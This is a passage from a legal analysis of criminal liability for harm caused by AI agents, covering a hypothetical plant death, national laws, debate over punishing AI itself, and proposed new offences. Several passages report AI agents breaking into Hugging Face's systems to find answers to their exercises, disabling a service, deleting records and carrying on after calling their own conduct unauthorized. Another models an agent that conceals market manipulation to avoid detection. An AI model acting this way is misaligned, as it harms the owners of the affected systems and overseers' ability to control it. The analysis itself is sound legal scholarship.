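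The AI Act's new ban on "nudifier" systems, in force since 2 December 2026, is more specific. It covers AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution for the same conduct, though member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice. The ban does not apply to the earlier events that led to the Paris investigation of X, but in later cases it will help establish which safeguards a provider should have had.

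### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities and transport. Businesses that provide such AI must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically feasible, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records of these measures.

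This is of limited help in the plant case, because the list does not mention chemical plants as such and the duties fall on businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services to others. A company that merely uses somebody else's agent to run its ventilation is probably a "user" under the Act and so does not have these duties.

The sanctions are mild. If a business breaches its duties for high-impact AI, the science ministry can order it to comply. A business that ignores the order faces an administrative fine of up to ₩30 million, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A Korean prosecutor would learn much more about the chemical company's duties from the workplace safety statutes, which since the Aricell judgment clearly require a procedure for the particular danger.

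### Japan's AI Act and guidelines

Japan's AI Act of May 2025 is mainly about promoting AI. Under the Act, businesses are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but there are no penalties. The Act's wording is too general to help a court decide what a safety manager should have done.

The government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, revised in March 2026, are more detailed. They are voluntary, and ask companies to analyse the risks of each use, design a management system to control them, and improve it when problems appear. Under the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, published by Japan's economy ministry (METI) in April 2026, neither following nor ignoring the guidelines settles whether a company was negligent. But if a company analysed the risks properly and an unusual risk emerged anyway, this suggests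 that the harm was not foreseeable. If it took reasonable measures against the risks it did expect, it is less likely to have breached its duty to avoid harm.

A criminal court could reason in the same way. But Hihara wanted an official definition of each person's duties before an accident happens, and the guidelines do not provide one.

### AI that assists and AI that replaces

METI's guide distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on to act in a person's place. If the AI only assists, a human makes the final decision and must take as much care as they would without the AI. The developer's main duty is to explain the system's limits. The guide cites a 2018 case in Fukushima about a navigation system that sent a driver down a narrow, overgrown road where trees scratched the car. The court rejected the claim against the manufacturers because the driver should have judged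 the road for themselves.

AI belongs in the other category only if relying on it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a human decision each time, and if it is accurate and safe enough, typically at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same work. The user then has to design and run the whole process carefully, but need not catch every mistake. METI bases this on cases about cash machines, in which Japan's Supreme Court examined how the bank had set up and managed the whole withdrawal system, because no employee had checked the individual withdrawal.

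The guide gives the example of an agent that answers customers' questions for a company selling online courses. The agent finds misleading information on the internet and tells a customer that a course qualifies for a public subsidy, although the company's records show that it does not. METI thinks such an agent could belong to either category. If the company relies on the agent, it may have to pass important questions to a human. If the agent only assists, having too few employees to check its answers can itself be a breach of duty. The developer may have to ensure that the agent handles outside information and tools properly. The guide does not go into more detail because methods for assessing the risks of agents are still developing.

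Formally, the plant's agent only assists, because the supervisor approves every change. The company therefore needed enough staff to check the requests. If it claims instead that it relied on the agent, it must show that the whole process was at least as safe as having an employee open the door and look. The energy savings would not help it much, because under the guide such benefits cannot make up for doubtful accuracy where life or health is at stake. In both cases, the company's mistake lies in how it organised the work.

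The developer could use the navigation case to argue that the supervisor's decision came between its agent and the death. That argument is good if the developer did not know how the plant would use the agent. It is much weaker if the developer designed the approval screen and knew how many requests it would display, because the guide calls for protective design where users cannot easily control the risk.

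### Why a civil standard does not carry over automatically

METI's guide deals with compensation rather than punishment. In the leather spray judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice warned against applying civil liability principles to criminal responsibility without examining them first.

Civil courts can also make negligence easier for the victim to prove. In 1996 Japan's Supreme Court held that if a doctor ignores the precautions on a drug's package insert and an accident results, negligence should be presumed unless the doctor had a good reason. In a 1957 case about an infected injection, the court found that either the solution had been defective or the doctor had not disinfected the instrument properly, and did not have to decide which. The guide suggests that similar reasoning may occasionally be appropriate for AI. In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence is an obstacle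 to such reasoning. A manager who ignored the developer's instructions may well have been careless, but the prosecution has to prove it. A court also cannot convict a manager on proof that either the manager or somebody else made a mistake.

Civil courts can reduce damages if the victim was partly at fault, but a criminal court must convict or acquit. A civil court can also hold a company liable for its employees' negligence, whereas a company cannot be convicted under Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code.

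It is safer to infer that a person who took enough care to avoid paying damages for negligence is not criminally negligent either, because it would be odd to punish them on the same facts. The guide may therefore be more useful to the defence than to the prosecution.

### A supervisor who cannot follow the agent

If walking to a room, looking inside and coming back takes ten minutes, checking 300 rooms would take 50 hours, so the plant would need seven supervisors per shift instead of one. Even if only one request in a thousand concerned an occupied room that the agent had classified as empty, the supervisor would receive such a request about once every three shifts. Anyone who knew these figures could therefore have foreseen that the supervisor would eventually approve a fatal request.

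More time would not be enough if the screen showed only a room number and the agent's confidence. A longer explanation might take more than 96 seconds to read, and it might be misleading, since a model's stated reasons are not always those that produced its decision. The supervisor needs a fact they can check independently of the agent, such as a motion sensor reading or a colleague's report that the room is empty.

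The AI Act requires people who oversee AI systems to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even where it is not binding, this standard helps to distinguish real from nominal control. It sets no limit on how many decisions one person may handle, but a supervisor with 96 seconds for each can hardly have the necessary support.

The safety manager may present the approval records as proof that a human checked every change. But if the manager knew how many requests there were, the records are evidence of the manager's carelessness. They could also be used against the supervisor if they show that the supervisor approved each request within three seconds and did nothing for most of the shift, because the supervisor then had much more time than the average suggests and did not use it.

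### What logs can prove

Good logs can show which command closed the vent, what data the agent had received, which version of the model was running, who approved the request and how long that person took. They may also show who opened an earlier warning. Logs are often the most important evidence because the court has to judge what people did and knew.

The chemical company probably holds the ventilation and approval records, while the developer or a cloud provider may hold the model's inputs and outputs. METI notes that victims in civil cases rarely have such material and that companies may refuse to produce trade secrets. Criminal investigators are better placed, because a trade secret does not normally prevent a search under a warrant. But they must act quickly, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply yet and may never apply to this agent. Since August 2026,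 EU rules on electronic evidence have let German and French authorities order many online service providers operating in the EU to hand over data without help from foreign authorities. These rules may not cover every developer of agents.

Regulators may not be able to fill the gaps. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Information the Office collects under these powers can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so prosecutors may have to obtain the same documents themselves. They can still read the decisions the Office must publish.

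If a company destroys a document to keep it from the victim, a Japanese civil court may treat the victim's account of its contents as true. A criminal court cannot convict someone of negligence on that basis. Destroying evidence can be a separate offence, but in Japan and South Korea only if the evidence relates to someone else's criminal case.

The cause of the agent's error may remain unclear even with complete logs. If investigators have the same version of the model and the same inputs, they can run it again and change one input at a time. If correcting a faulty sensor reading leads the model to classify the room as occupied, the faulty reading probably caused the error. Such tests are less conclusive if the model gives different outputs for the same input. They also don't show what a better-trained model would have done.

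Statistics do not solve this problem. In another of METI's examples, a company should have used an inspection system that detects 90% of foreign objects but used one that detects 70%, and an undetected object injures someone. Out of 100 objects, the worse system misses 30 and the better one 10. If the better system would have found everything the worse one found, it would have found 20 of the 30 missed objects, so the chance that it would have prevented this injury is about two in three. That is too low for a conviction in any of the four countries.

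A civil court may be able to award partial damages when the facts are uncertain. In 1994 an Osaka court awarded some people who might have had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, between 15% and 40% of a base amount, depending on how likely they were to have it. A criminal court cannot use this method, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) thinks it could apply to AI in civil cases only in limited circumstances.

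## Could the AI system itself be punished?

Sometimes a court will find no person or company guilty even though the logs show exactly what an agent did. A few scholars think the agent itself should be punished in such cases. None of the four countries allows this, so punishing an agent would require new legislation, and most criminal lawyers think that would be a mistake.

### Quarck's argument for an "e-person"

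Lasse Ferdinand Quarck defends the idea in a prize-winning doctoral thesis from Kiel University, published in 2025. Surveying the debate in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini calls Quarck "the German Exception". Spilgies (2026) reviews the thesis critically in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* and quotes it at length.

Quarck considers it intolerable that nobody is punished when permitted risk protects careful developers and users. On this view, people would stop trusting that the law still applied if harmful conduct met with no response, so the state needs somebody to punish, and only the system is left. Other scholars doubt that permitted risk leaves a serious gap.

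A defendant must be able to act and to be culpable. Quarck would punish only "strong" AI, meaning systems whose abilities match a human's. Quarck expected these to be some decades away, an estimate that now looks too long. Such a system pursues goals and can take account of consequences. Quarck argues that an observer can therefore attribute a will to it, much as courts infer intention from a human defendant's behaviour.

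Culpability is harder to establish. In 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice described guilt as deciding to do wrong when one could have done right. This seems to require free will, which nobody can prove even in humans. Quarck concludes that it is enough if the defendant experiences itself as free and might really be free. A system whose behaviour was provably predetermined could not be guilty, so the thesis assumes that the behaviour of autonomous robots is not predetermined. Parliament could then make them "e-persons", with fewer rights than humans, by amending the Criminal Code or passing a separate code for AI.

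### If companies can be punished, why not machines?

A French court can convict a company of involuntary homicide even though a company, like an AI system, has no mind. Lisa Möllenbeck relies heavily on this analogy in *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Criminal law for machines", 2025), according to Schiemann's review, *Lisa Möllenbeck* (2026). Möllenbeck accepts that machines are still too different from humans to commit offences under existing law, but she sees a "retribution gap" because people want to punish AI that has hurt someone and cannot do so.

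The analogy does show that legislators can adapt criminal law to new kinds of defendant. Hörnle calls the objection that robots do not fit the traditional idea of guilt "at best a weak argument". Quarck adds that punishing companies in Austria has not damaged the rest of its criminal law.

But the law punishes a company only for something that people did or failed to do. A company also has money to lose, and managers who can read the judgment and change how the company works. An agent has no money unless the law requires somebody to provide it. If the developer had to pay into a fund for its agent, fining the agent would indirectly fine the developer without proof of fault.

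Quarck and Möllenbeck both accept the analogy between AI systems and companies only in part. Quarck denies that companies can act or be guilty, and mainly borrows the idea that a non-human can be a "social actor". Möllenbeck rejects treating AI exactly like a company, and her final proposal is milder than her title suggests. The state would reprogram a harmful system or order its manufacturer to do so, and this would count as a disciplinary measure, not a punishment. Schiemann objects that disciplinary law exists to protect institutions from breaches of duty by their own members. She would prefer rules on liability combined with a power of control, and she doubts that people want to punish machines.

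### Why most lawyers reject the idea

*Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024) gives the majority's main reason, arguing that AI systems cannot see themselves as morally responsible or understand what retribution is. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, who wrote the paper as independent experts for a Council of Europe committee, also see no current need to make AI systems legal persons.

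*'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) explains that an AI agent may respond to the financial cost of manipulating a market, but not to the moral reason that manipulation wrongs other people. Small children and people with certain mental disorders can also act intentionally, but the law does not blame them if they cannot respond to moral reasons.

Hörnle would set a lower standard, under which it might be enough for a robot to understand what people consider right and wrong, and why, and to adapt its behaviour accordingly. She does not think it would have to know what being hurt feels like. Even this standard would be hard to apply to the OpenAI agent that described its own conduct as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Knowingly doing something forbidden is the clearest case of guilt in a human, but the agent's written statement may have had no influence on what it did next.

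Punishment also normally takes something away, such as money or freedom, and it is unclear what an agent would lose. Hörnle considers a trial that ends only in formal blame. This might comfort victims by confirming that they were wronged rather than unlucky, but the public might see it as a travesty. She thinks only empirical research could settle this. She doubts that punishment would deter a robot, because threats are meant for people who know a rule and are tempted to break it, whereas a robot mainly has to identify the right action. But public condemnation of a product might make its manufacturer more careful.

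It is also unclear whether the court would convict the plant's agent or the model it runs on. The agent may be one of thousands of copies of that model, each with its own goal and permissions. Switching off this copy would leave the same weakness in the others, while switching off the model would also affect customers who use it for unrelated tasks.

The most serious practical danger is that convicting an AI system would shield the people who profit from it. The safety manager could argue that the court had already convicted the culprit. Spilgies points out that punishing AI relieves the people behind it of responsibility but also affects them substantially. If a court shut down the plant's agent, the developer would lose its licence fee and the chemical company would lose its energy savings, even though the court had not examined whether either was at fault.

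### Spilgies's criticism of Quarck

Spilgies disputes the first step of Quarck's argument. When a machine kills someone and nobody goes to prison, people will lose trust in the law only if they see the machine as able to defy it. A falling tree that kills a walker does not weaken the ban on killing. Quarck would have to show that people see robots differently from trees, but according to Spilgies, Quarck only asserts that punishment is necessary. The same reasoning would justify punishing children. Later in the thesis, Quarck concedes that society can need a sanction only where it can attribute guilt, so the need for punishment cannot be a reason for finding the machine guilty.

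Spilgies also accuses Quarck of wavering over whether intelligence, will and guilt are facts about a system, which people can discover or get wrong, or whether society creates them by treating the system in a certain way. Quarck writes that society ascribes intelligence, but then suggests measuring it with IQ tests and warns that observers can be mistaken, which makes sense only if intelligence is a fact about the system. He also wants an interdisciplinary panel to determine when AI is strong enough to be an e-person. Spilgies objects that no panel can discover a threshold that exists only because society ascribes it.

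Quarck's description of the machine also changes. He treats it as controllable when he dismisses fears of dangerous AI, as unpredictable when he argues that humans cannot be held responsible, and as free when he argues that it can be guilty. When he discusses sanctions, he treats it as controllable again, because he expects reprogramming to be extremely effective.

Quarck's best reply is that courts treat humans in much the same way. They infer conditional intent from how dangerous the conduct was, and they assume free will without proof. Spilgies answers that most German lawyers regard intention as a psychological fact, and dangerous conduct as only evidence of it. Quarck also wants both real capacities and social recognition because, if recognition were enough, a simple chatbot that merely seemed to understand people could become a legal person.

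The reply partly succeeds, because a law can require a real capacity and still set the threshold by convention. Germany does not punish children under 14, however mature they are. Legislators could similarly require an AI system to pass certain tests before recognising it as a person. But this would not show any need to punish it. Quarck argues that the law should follow if society comes to regard agents as persons. This relies on a prediction about society, so it supports waiting until the prediction comes true.

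In a 2020 article, Quarck had taken the more consistent position that guilt depends on society's need to hold someone responsible, so it does not matter whether a brain or an algorithm made the decision. Quarck abandons this view in the thesis. Returning to it would avoid the inconsistency, but would make it even more important to prove that society has such a need.

At the end of the thesis, Quarck himself doubts that a sanction on AI would be criminal punishment. He reasons that an AI system would not be an equal member of society, so blaming it would carry less weight than blaming a human. He suggests preventive measures or a new kind of sanction instead. Spilgies calls this the thesis's central contradiction. It also brings Quarck's position close to Möllenbeck's, since both consider reprogramming useful but neither firmly defends it as punishment.

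### Agents as neither persons nor things

A research project described in the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* places AI agents in a new category between persons and things. It argues that AI agents, like children, may intentionally do what the law forbids but are not culpable, so they should not be punished. It adds that people can build obedience to the law into AI agents' decision-making beforehand, which they cannot do with children. Elina Nerantzi, who leads the project, defended a thesis with the same argument in April 2026, according to the European University Institute's *AI-Crime* (2026).

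The project applies the term "AI crime" only if an agent pursues its goal by means that would be criminal if a human used them with the necessary state of mind. The intrusion into Hugging Face seems to fit this definition, because the agents broke into its systems to look for answers to their exercises. The death at the plant does not, because the agent had predicted that the room was empty.

Nerantzi and Sartor explain how deterrence could work on an agent that compares the expected benefits of its options. Suppose a trading agent gains 10 units by manipulating the market undetected, but only 8 if it is detected, because its owner's reputation suffers. Lawful trading brings 2. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected value of manipulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. If its calculation also includes a sanction of 100 for detected manipulation,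 the expected value falls to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the agent trades lawfully. Including the sanction in the calculation is enough to deter the agent, so nobody has to punish it afterwards.

A weakness of this method is that it rewards concealment. If the agent learns to reduce the chance of detection to 2%, manipulation is worth about 8 despite the sanction, so the agent resumes it. The developer could apply the sanction regardless of detection, but it would then differ little from a ban. Nerantzi and Sartor also consider fixed bans, and suggest combining them with penalties. The developer could forbid killing outright and attach large penalties to less serious offences. They do not want every rule to be absolute, because breaking one is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency.

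They acknowledged in 2024 that agents of this kind were still rare. An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit list of disadvantages to weigh, so a developer could not simply add a sanction to it and would have to rely on training and technical barriers.

The same idea might have helped at the plant, even though the death was not an AI crime by the project's definition. If closing a vent saves €2 and the agent estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody is inside, assigning any cost above €2,000 to a death would lead the agent to leave the vent open. But this works only if the estimate is roughly right.

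Under the project's approach, only people who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly to an agent could be punished. Existing negligence law can cover both failures if somebody dies, but not if an agent breaks into a computer, so the approach would need new offences for many of the cases it was designed for. It may not need a new category of actor, since the law can require owners to control their dogs without treating dogs as partly persons.

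### What would sanctions add to existing safety powers?

Shutting down or retraining a dangerous system can be sensible, but it does not require convicting the system first. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez write that a robot that disobeyed its built-in orders would have to be deactivated and withdrawn from the market, but they do not call this punishment. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw dangerous systems. Workplace safety authorities can order a company to stop using dangerous equipment, or ask a court to order this.

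These powers depend on danger rather than guilt, so the authorities can use them before anyone is hurt. They can also be more precise. At the plant, an authority could prohibit the agent from closing vents but let it continue to adjust the lighting. A criminal court would have to wait until the end of a trial, and by then the developer would probably have replaced that version of the agent. If copies were already running on servers abroad, a conviction would be no easier to enforce than a safety order.

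Somebody also has to check that retraining worked and did not create new faults. The developer is usually best placed to retrain the system and an independent tester to check the result, and neither needs a criminal judgment to do so. Calling the retraining a punishment would also create a dilemma for supporters of e-persons. If the system is a thing, repairing it is enough, but if it is a person capable of guilt, the state would be forcibly rewriting a person's mind. Spilgies recalls that another scholar, Sascha Ziemann, raised constitutional concerns when the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed reprogramming as punishment.

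Convicting the AI system could add a public statement that the victim was wronged, which might matter more to the dead worker's family than what happens to the software. But a trial of the safety manager or the company can provide that statement if either was at fault. If nobody was, the family could still learn from an independent investigation why the air went off.

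## What new offences and exemptions have been proposed?

Lawyers have proposed new offences for managers who run a dangerous agent, even if nobody is hurt, and for people who carelessly let an agent break into somebody else's computer. Independent investigations do not punish the former, and the four criminal codes seldom cover the latter. Lawyers have also proposed an exemption for people who took proper care. Italy, another civil-law country, has already made one of these ideas law.

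| Proposal | Conduct | State of mind | Possible defendants | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangerment: Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code | Omitting safety measures or human oversight for a high-risk AI system and so creating a concrete danger | Intention or gross negligence | People who design, train, produce, market or professionally use the system | 1 to 5 years, or 2 to 8 if the public or the state is in danger; less for gross negligence |
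| Breach of AI safety duties: Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez | Designing, training or deploying a system in breach of the Council of Europe's AI convention | Left to each country | Anyone with such a duty | Left to each country |
| Negligent computer offence: Article 350b of the Dutch Criminal Code as a model | Carelessly causing the unlawful deletion or alteration of data, with serious damage to the data | Negligence | Anyone | Up to 1 month or a fine |
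| Defective organisation: Weigend | Failing to keep proper control of a robot that causes harm | At least negligence | Companies that control the robot and benefit from it | A corporate sanction |

### Italy's offence of omitting safety measures

In Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's parliament left it to the government to create the endangerment offence. Under Article 24, the government must write one or more offences, intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using an AI system. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to individual or public safety, or to the security of the state. Parliament also asked the government to specify how courts should attribute responsibility for offences involving AI, taking account of how much control a person really had over the system.

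Picotti objects that parliament gave the government no clear guiding criteria for the new offences. The objection is serious because Italy's constitution allows parliament to delegate legislation only if it first sets out the principles. It is even more serious for criminal law, because parliament is supposed to decide what counts as a crime.

The government acted within a year, with Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. The decree has been in force since 30 September, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*. It adds Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code, directly after an older offence of deliberately removing or omitting workplace safety devices. The penalties in the table come from the draft decree, which Rinaldini (2026) analyses in *Intelligenza artificiale*.

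The article covers only systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A person commits the offence by omitting technical measures that would prevent malfunctions, or the necessary human oversight, if the omission puts somebody in real danger. Under a separate paragraph, intentionally altering how a high-risk system works carries up to six years in prison, or ten if the alteration endangers the public or the state.

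Gross negligence is enough for the omission but not for the alteration. The drafters took this threshold from a 2017 law on the criminal liability of doctors, who also make difficult decisions with incomplete knowledge. Rinaldini still fears that courts will apply it too broadly. Technical standards for AI change quickly, and even a diligent operator may be unable to foresee what a complex system will do. A court that called every serious malfunction gross negligence would in effect impose strict liability. The reply is that the prosecution must prove both a gross departure from proper care and a concrete danger, so an ordinary technical mistake is not a crime.

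A late change to the draft added a separate rule for professional users (deployers) who *intentionally* fail to provide human oversight. If the courts read this rule as exhaustive, a deployer who was only grossly negligent about oversight will not be guilty. The change is hard to defend because only the deployer knows how many people it has assigned to supervise the system and what else they have to do, even if it understands the system less well than the developer does.

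The restriction to high-risk systems also produces odd results. Rinaldini gives the example of an industrial company that uses AI to filter job applications. That system is likely to be high-risk, but it can hardly endanger anyone's life. The plant's agent may not be high-risk. The EU has also postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, so defendants will probably argue that they cannot have omitted measures that the AI Act did not yet require. Prosecutors can reply that the Italian article requires suitable measures even if no EU duty applies yet.

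### Would the Italian offence change the plant case?

If Germany had adopted Article 437-bis and the plant's agent had counted as high-risk, the main difference would have been that prosecutors could have acted earlier. After the incident in the other customer's storeroom, they could have investigated the people responsible there, even though the person inside left with only a headache. They could also have investigated the chemical company's managers before anyone died, if a worker had been in a room without air and got out in time.

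If the worker has died, the offence adds little to the case against the safety manager, who already faces up to five years in prison for negligent killing. It would be more useful against people at the developer's company. To convict them of negligent killing, prosecutors have to show that better training or testing would have saved this worker, which is often impossible with a neural network. For the endangerment offence, they would have to show that the omission exposed workers to a concrete danger, which would be much easier if the developer had never tested the agent on occupied rooms. But a developer that included too few night shifts in its tests was probably not grossly negligent, and would remain unpunished.

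This offence punishes those who failed to arrange proper oversight. The supervisor, who tried to carry out an unworkable procedure designed by someone else, would therefore be less likely to be convicted of it than of negligent killing.

The offence would be less new in South Korea and Japan. South Korea's Occupational Safety and Health Act already punishes a failure to take required safety measures with up to five years in prison, even if nobody is hurt. The Japanese equivalent carries up to six months. However, both offences require intention and protect workers, not the public. France's offence of deliberately endangering others protects both groups but requires the breach of a precise legal duty. The Italian article does not require the breach of such a duty, so the offence would be easier to apply to new technology, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what it requires.

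### Punishing the breach itself

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that countries could punish people for breaching AI safety duties even without a concrete danger. They start from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which requires countries to ensure accountability for AI systems and to protect human rights. They suggest penalties for designing, training or using a system in breach of these obligations, particularly if the breach leads to false or hidden information. They would also consider making it an offence to supply or use a system that national or European law prohibits. One of their examples is failing to update a system after someone has recognised a flaw that threatens critical infrastructure.

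The convention is much too general to serve as a criminal statute. It requires governments to adopt suitable measures, but an engineer could not work out from it which tests to run before a release. In June 2026 it had 20 signatories but was not yet in force because it needed more ratifications. Many breaches of the duties that Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez mention, such as those on copyright in training data, are unrelated to safety.

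They anticipate part of this objection by insisting that any new offence be clear, and they suggest concentrating on the most serious crimes or on high-risk systems. A legislature could also punish breaches in two steps, as German product safety law does. Under that law, a first breach normally leads to a regulatory fine, but someone who persistently repeats an intentional breach, or endangers another person's life or health by committing one, faces up to a year in prison.

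For AI agents, the regulator could first issue an order, such as to stop an agent from closing vents until it has an independent sensor. Ignoring that order would be the crime. This would largely solve the problem of vagueness, because the order would tell the defendant exactly what to do. It would also be stricter than South Korea's AI Basic Act, which only imposes an administrative fine in this situation. The weakness is that regulators usually issue orders after something has gone wrong.

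Companies will also object that they could pay twice, since the AI Act already provides for large administrative fines. This objection has some force, because the rule against double punishment may protect companies, but it has little force for individual managers, who are not punished when the regulator fines their company.

### A negligent computer offence

For computer intrusions, Nerantzi's idea of punishing people who delegate carelessly to an agent would be a negligent version of the existing offences. The Netherlands has had a similar offence since 1993. Article 350b of its Criminal Code applies when a person's carelessness causes someone's data to be unlawfully deleted or altered, or made unusable or inaccessible, and the data is seriously damaged as a result. The maximum penalty is one month in prison or a fine. Dutch law also punishes carelessly spreading harmful software.

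Critics can point out that nearly everyone who runs software makes mistakes. A student's web crawler may enter a directory that its owner forgot to lock, and it would be absurd to treat the student as a criminal. The Dutch provision deals with this by requiring serious damage and keeping the penalty low, but it does not cover access alone. A legislature that also wanted to cover access could limit the offence to gross negligence by people who run agents capable of breaking into protected systems. Such people have chosen a dangerous tool, so it is reasonable to expect more of them than of the student.

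International cooperation is another difficulty. If Germany punished negligent intrusion and the United States did not, American authorities could refuse to extradite suspects and might refuse to hand over evidence. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that countries could agree on a list of offences for which they would cooperate without checking whether both punish the conduct. This would help much only if the countries that host the largest AI developers joined, and they have the least reason to.

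A negligent access offence could change the result for the intrusions of 2026. Prosecutors would probably concentrate on OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after the agents had disabled an internal service in July. The people who made this decision did not know everything that another team had seen in May, which is a good defence to an intentional offence but a poor one to negligence if they could have found out by asking. They could still cite the repairs they had made first, and the court would have to decide whether a careful person would have looked for other ways the agents could get out before restarting.

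The case against Anthropic's staff or its testing partner might be simpler, although they seem to have been further from intending any crime. Prosecutors could ask why nobody had checked that Claude was offline before running an agent that was meant to carry out attacks, but they would still have to identify the person responsible for checking.

The Dutch version would cover much less of this. OpenAI's agents mostly entered systems and copied data, and the Dutch version does not cover copying. Claude deleted records in one incident, but prosecutors would have to prove that the deletion seriously damaged the victim's data.

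In Germany, an offence of negligent intrusion would also give companies a much stronger reason to watch their agents, because a careless intrusion could then be the underlying breach that section 130 of the Regulatory Offences Act requires.

German reform has so far moved in a different direction. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft bill to protect people who look for security flaws. Under the draft, access would not have been unauthorised if the person intended to find and report a flaw and the access was necessary for that. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed that month. It would not have helped OpenAI, because the agents entered Hugging Face's systems to find answers to their exercises. The draft shows that a legislature can protect useful research without accepting every accident during it. An offence based on negligence would need a similar exception.

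### Liability for bad organisation

Weigend would make companies liable for harm that nobody can trace to a particular human mistake. Italy's system of company liability, set up by a 2001 decree, is a more tested way to punish bad organisation. A company is liable if one of its managers or employees commits a listed offence in its interest or to its advantage. It can defend itself by proving that it had adopted and effectively applied an "organisational model", a set of rules and checks designed to prevent such offences. Under Article 8 of the decree, the company can be liable even if nobody can identify the offender.

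The 2026 decree adds Article 437-bis to the list. According to Rinaldini, the fine ranges from 600 to 1,000 "quotas", or about €155,000 to €1.55 million at the statutory value of a quota. A court can also suspend licences and exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies. The drafters left out a complete ban on the company's activity because they considered it disproportionate.

Studio Cataldi explains that a company gains an advantage if it saves money on safety checks or staff, or gets a product to market faster. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect it. Both points would count against the chemical company in the plant case, which saved money by not paying for the extra supervisors it needed.

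Such a system may encourage companies to buy impressive documents without changing their practices. Italy addresses this by requiring that the model worked in practice. Rinaldini advises companies to start by listing their AI systems and checking which are high-risk, then to decide who is responsible for each and record what they checked. The Korean Supreme Court demanded similar attention to particular dangers in the Aricell case.

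The Italian system still requires an offence by a human, even if that person remains unknown. It therefore covers less than Weigend's proposal when many people made small mistakes and none was grossly negligent. But under the Italian system, companies can find out fairly precisely what they have to do to defend themselves, which is the main thing missing from Weigend's proposal.

### Settlements that reward disclosure

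Inatani, who criticises prosecuting individuals, proposes that prosecutors be able to make an agreement with a company whose AI system caused harm. The company would disclose what happened, compensate the victims, correct its systems and accept supervision for some time. Prosecutors would drop the case if the company kept its promises, and take it to court if it hid something or did not improve. Inatani was a member of a study group of Japan's economy ministry that discussed such agreements in a 2020 report on governing new technology.

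The aim is to obtain information that only the company has. If investigators treat its engineers as suspects, they may spend years on the case and never explain the accident, while other customers keep using the same system.

A company has no reason to negotiate unless it faces a serious penalty, and without one, a lawyer would do best to advise the chemical company to say nothing. Japan would therefore first have to make companies liable for negligent killing, or at least raise the fines for breaches of safety law far above ¥500,000.

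France already has a procedure like this for other offences. Since 2016, prosecutors in corruption cases have been able to offer companies a "judicial agreement in the public interest". The company pays a fine of up to 30% of its average annual turnover and may have to accept a compliance programme for up to three years. A judge must approve the agreement at a public hearing, but the company is not convicted. In January 2020, Airbus agreed to pay France almost €2.1 billion in a bribery case. Parliament extended the procedure to environmental offences later that year but expressly excluded crimes against persons, so prosecutors could not use it for the death at the plant.

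Since 2018, Japanese prosecutors have also been able to reward suspects, including companies, for evidence against others in certain economic and drug cases. Offences against life and limb are again excluded. Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems, the first company to use the procedure, avoided prosecution over a bribe in Thailand by helping prosecutors charge three of its former executives and managers. Putting individuals on trial while sparing the company is close to the opposite of what Inatani wants.

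That case also illustrates one of the main objections, that companies may blame employees to protect themselves. At the plant, the supervisor would be the obvious person to blame. Another objection is that victims' families lose their trial. The families of those who died on flight AF447 waited almost 17 years for a conviction, and the fine was trivial, so they clearly valued something other than money. Supporters can reply that a 17-year wait is a good argument for settlements. A prosecutor could also insist on a detailed public account of what the company did wrong, and refuse any agreement that shielded managers who had ignored warnings.

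Settlements are more attractive for computer intrusions than for deaths, because fewer victims need a trial and one flaw may threaten thousands of other systems. Anthropic would have been a good candidate for a settlement in 2026, because it searched its own records and disclosed what it found. OpenAI would have deserved a much smaller reward, or none, if, as California alleges, it withheld information from investigators. But neither company faced much risk of criminal conviction, so Inatani's model would work only alongside a new offence, such as negligent intrusion.

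### Exempting people who met the state of the art

Many of these proposals worry developers, and Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also describe a way to reassure them. Countries could limit criminal liability to people who fell short of the state of the art or did not take reasonable measures to control the risk. Someone who met this standard would not be punished even if the system hurt somebody, though victims could still claim compensation and regulators could still act. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez give the example of a useful chatbot that invents a false and possibly defamatory statement once in 10,000 uses. They would also consider reducing or excluding liability if the injured person had contributed to the accident, for instance by failing to update an automated car.

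German law arguably reaches the same result through permitted risk. With a statute, however, developers could know before an accident what they may release. But the "state of the art" could come to mean whatever the industry usually does, a standard that helped the former presidents of JR West. If no developer tests its agents at night, a developer could argue that night tests are not part of the state of the art.

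Italy's exemption for doctors is a useful model. Under Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, a doctor who harms a patient through lack of skill is not punished if they followed recognised guidelines that suited the particular case. A similar exemption for AI could depend on guidelines from a public body rather than on industry practice. It should also end when someone receives a report of a danger that the guidelines did not cover.

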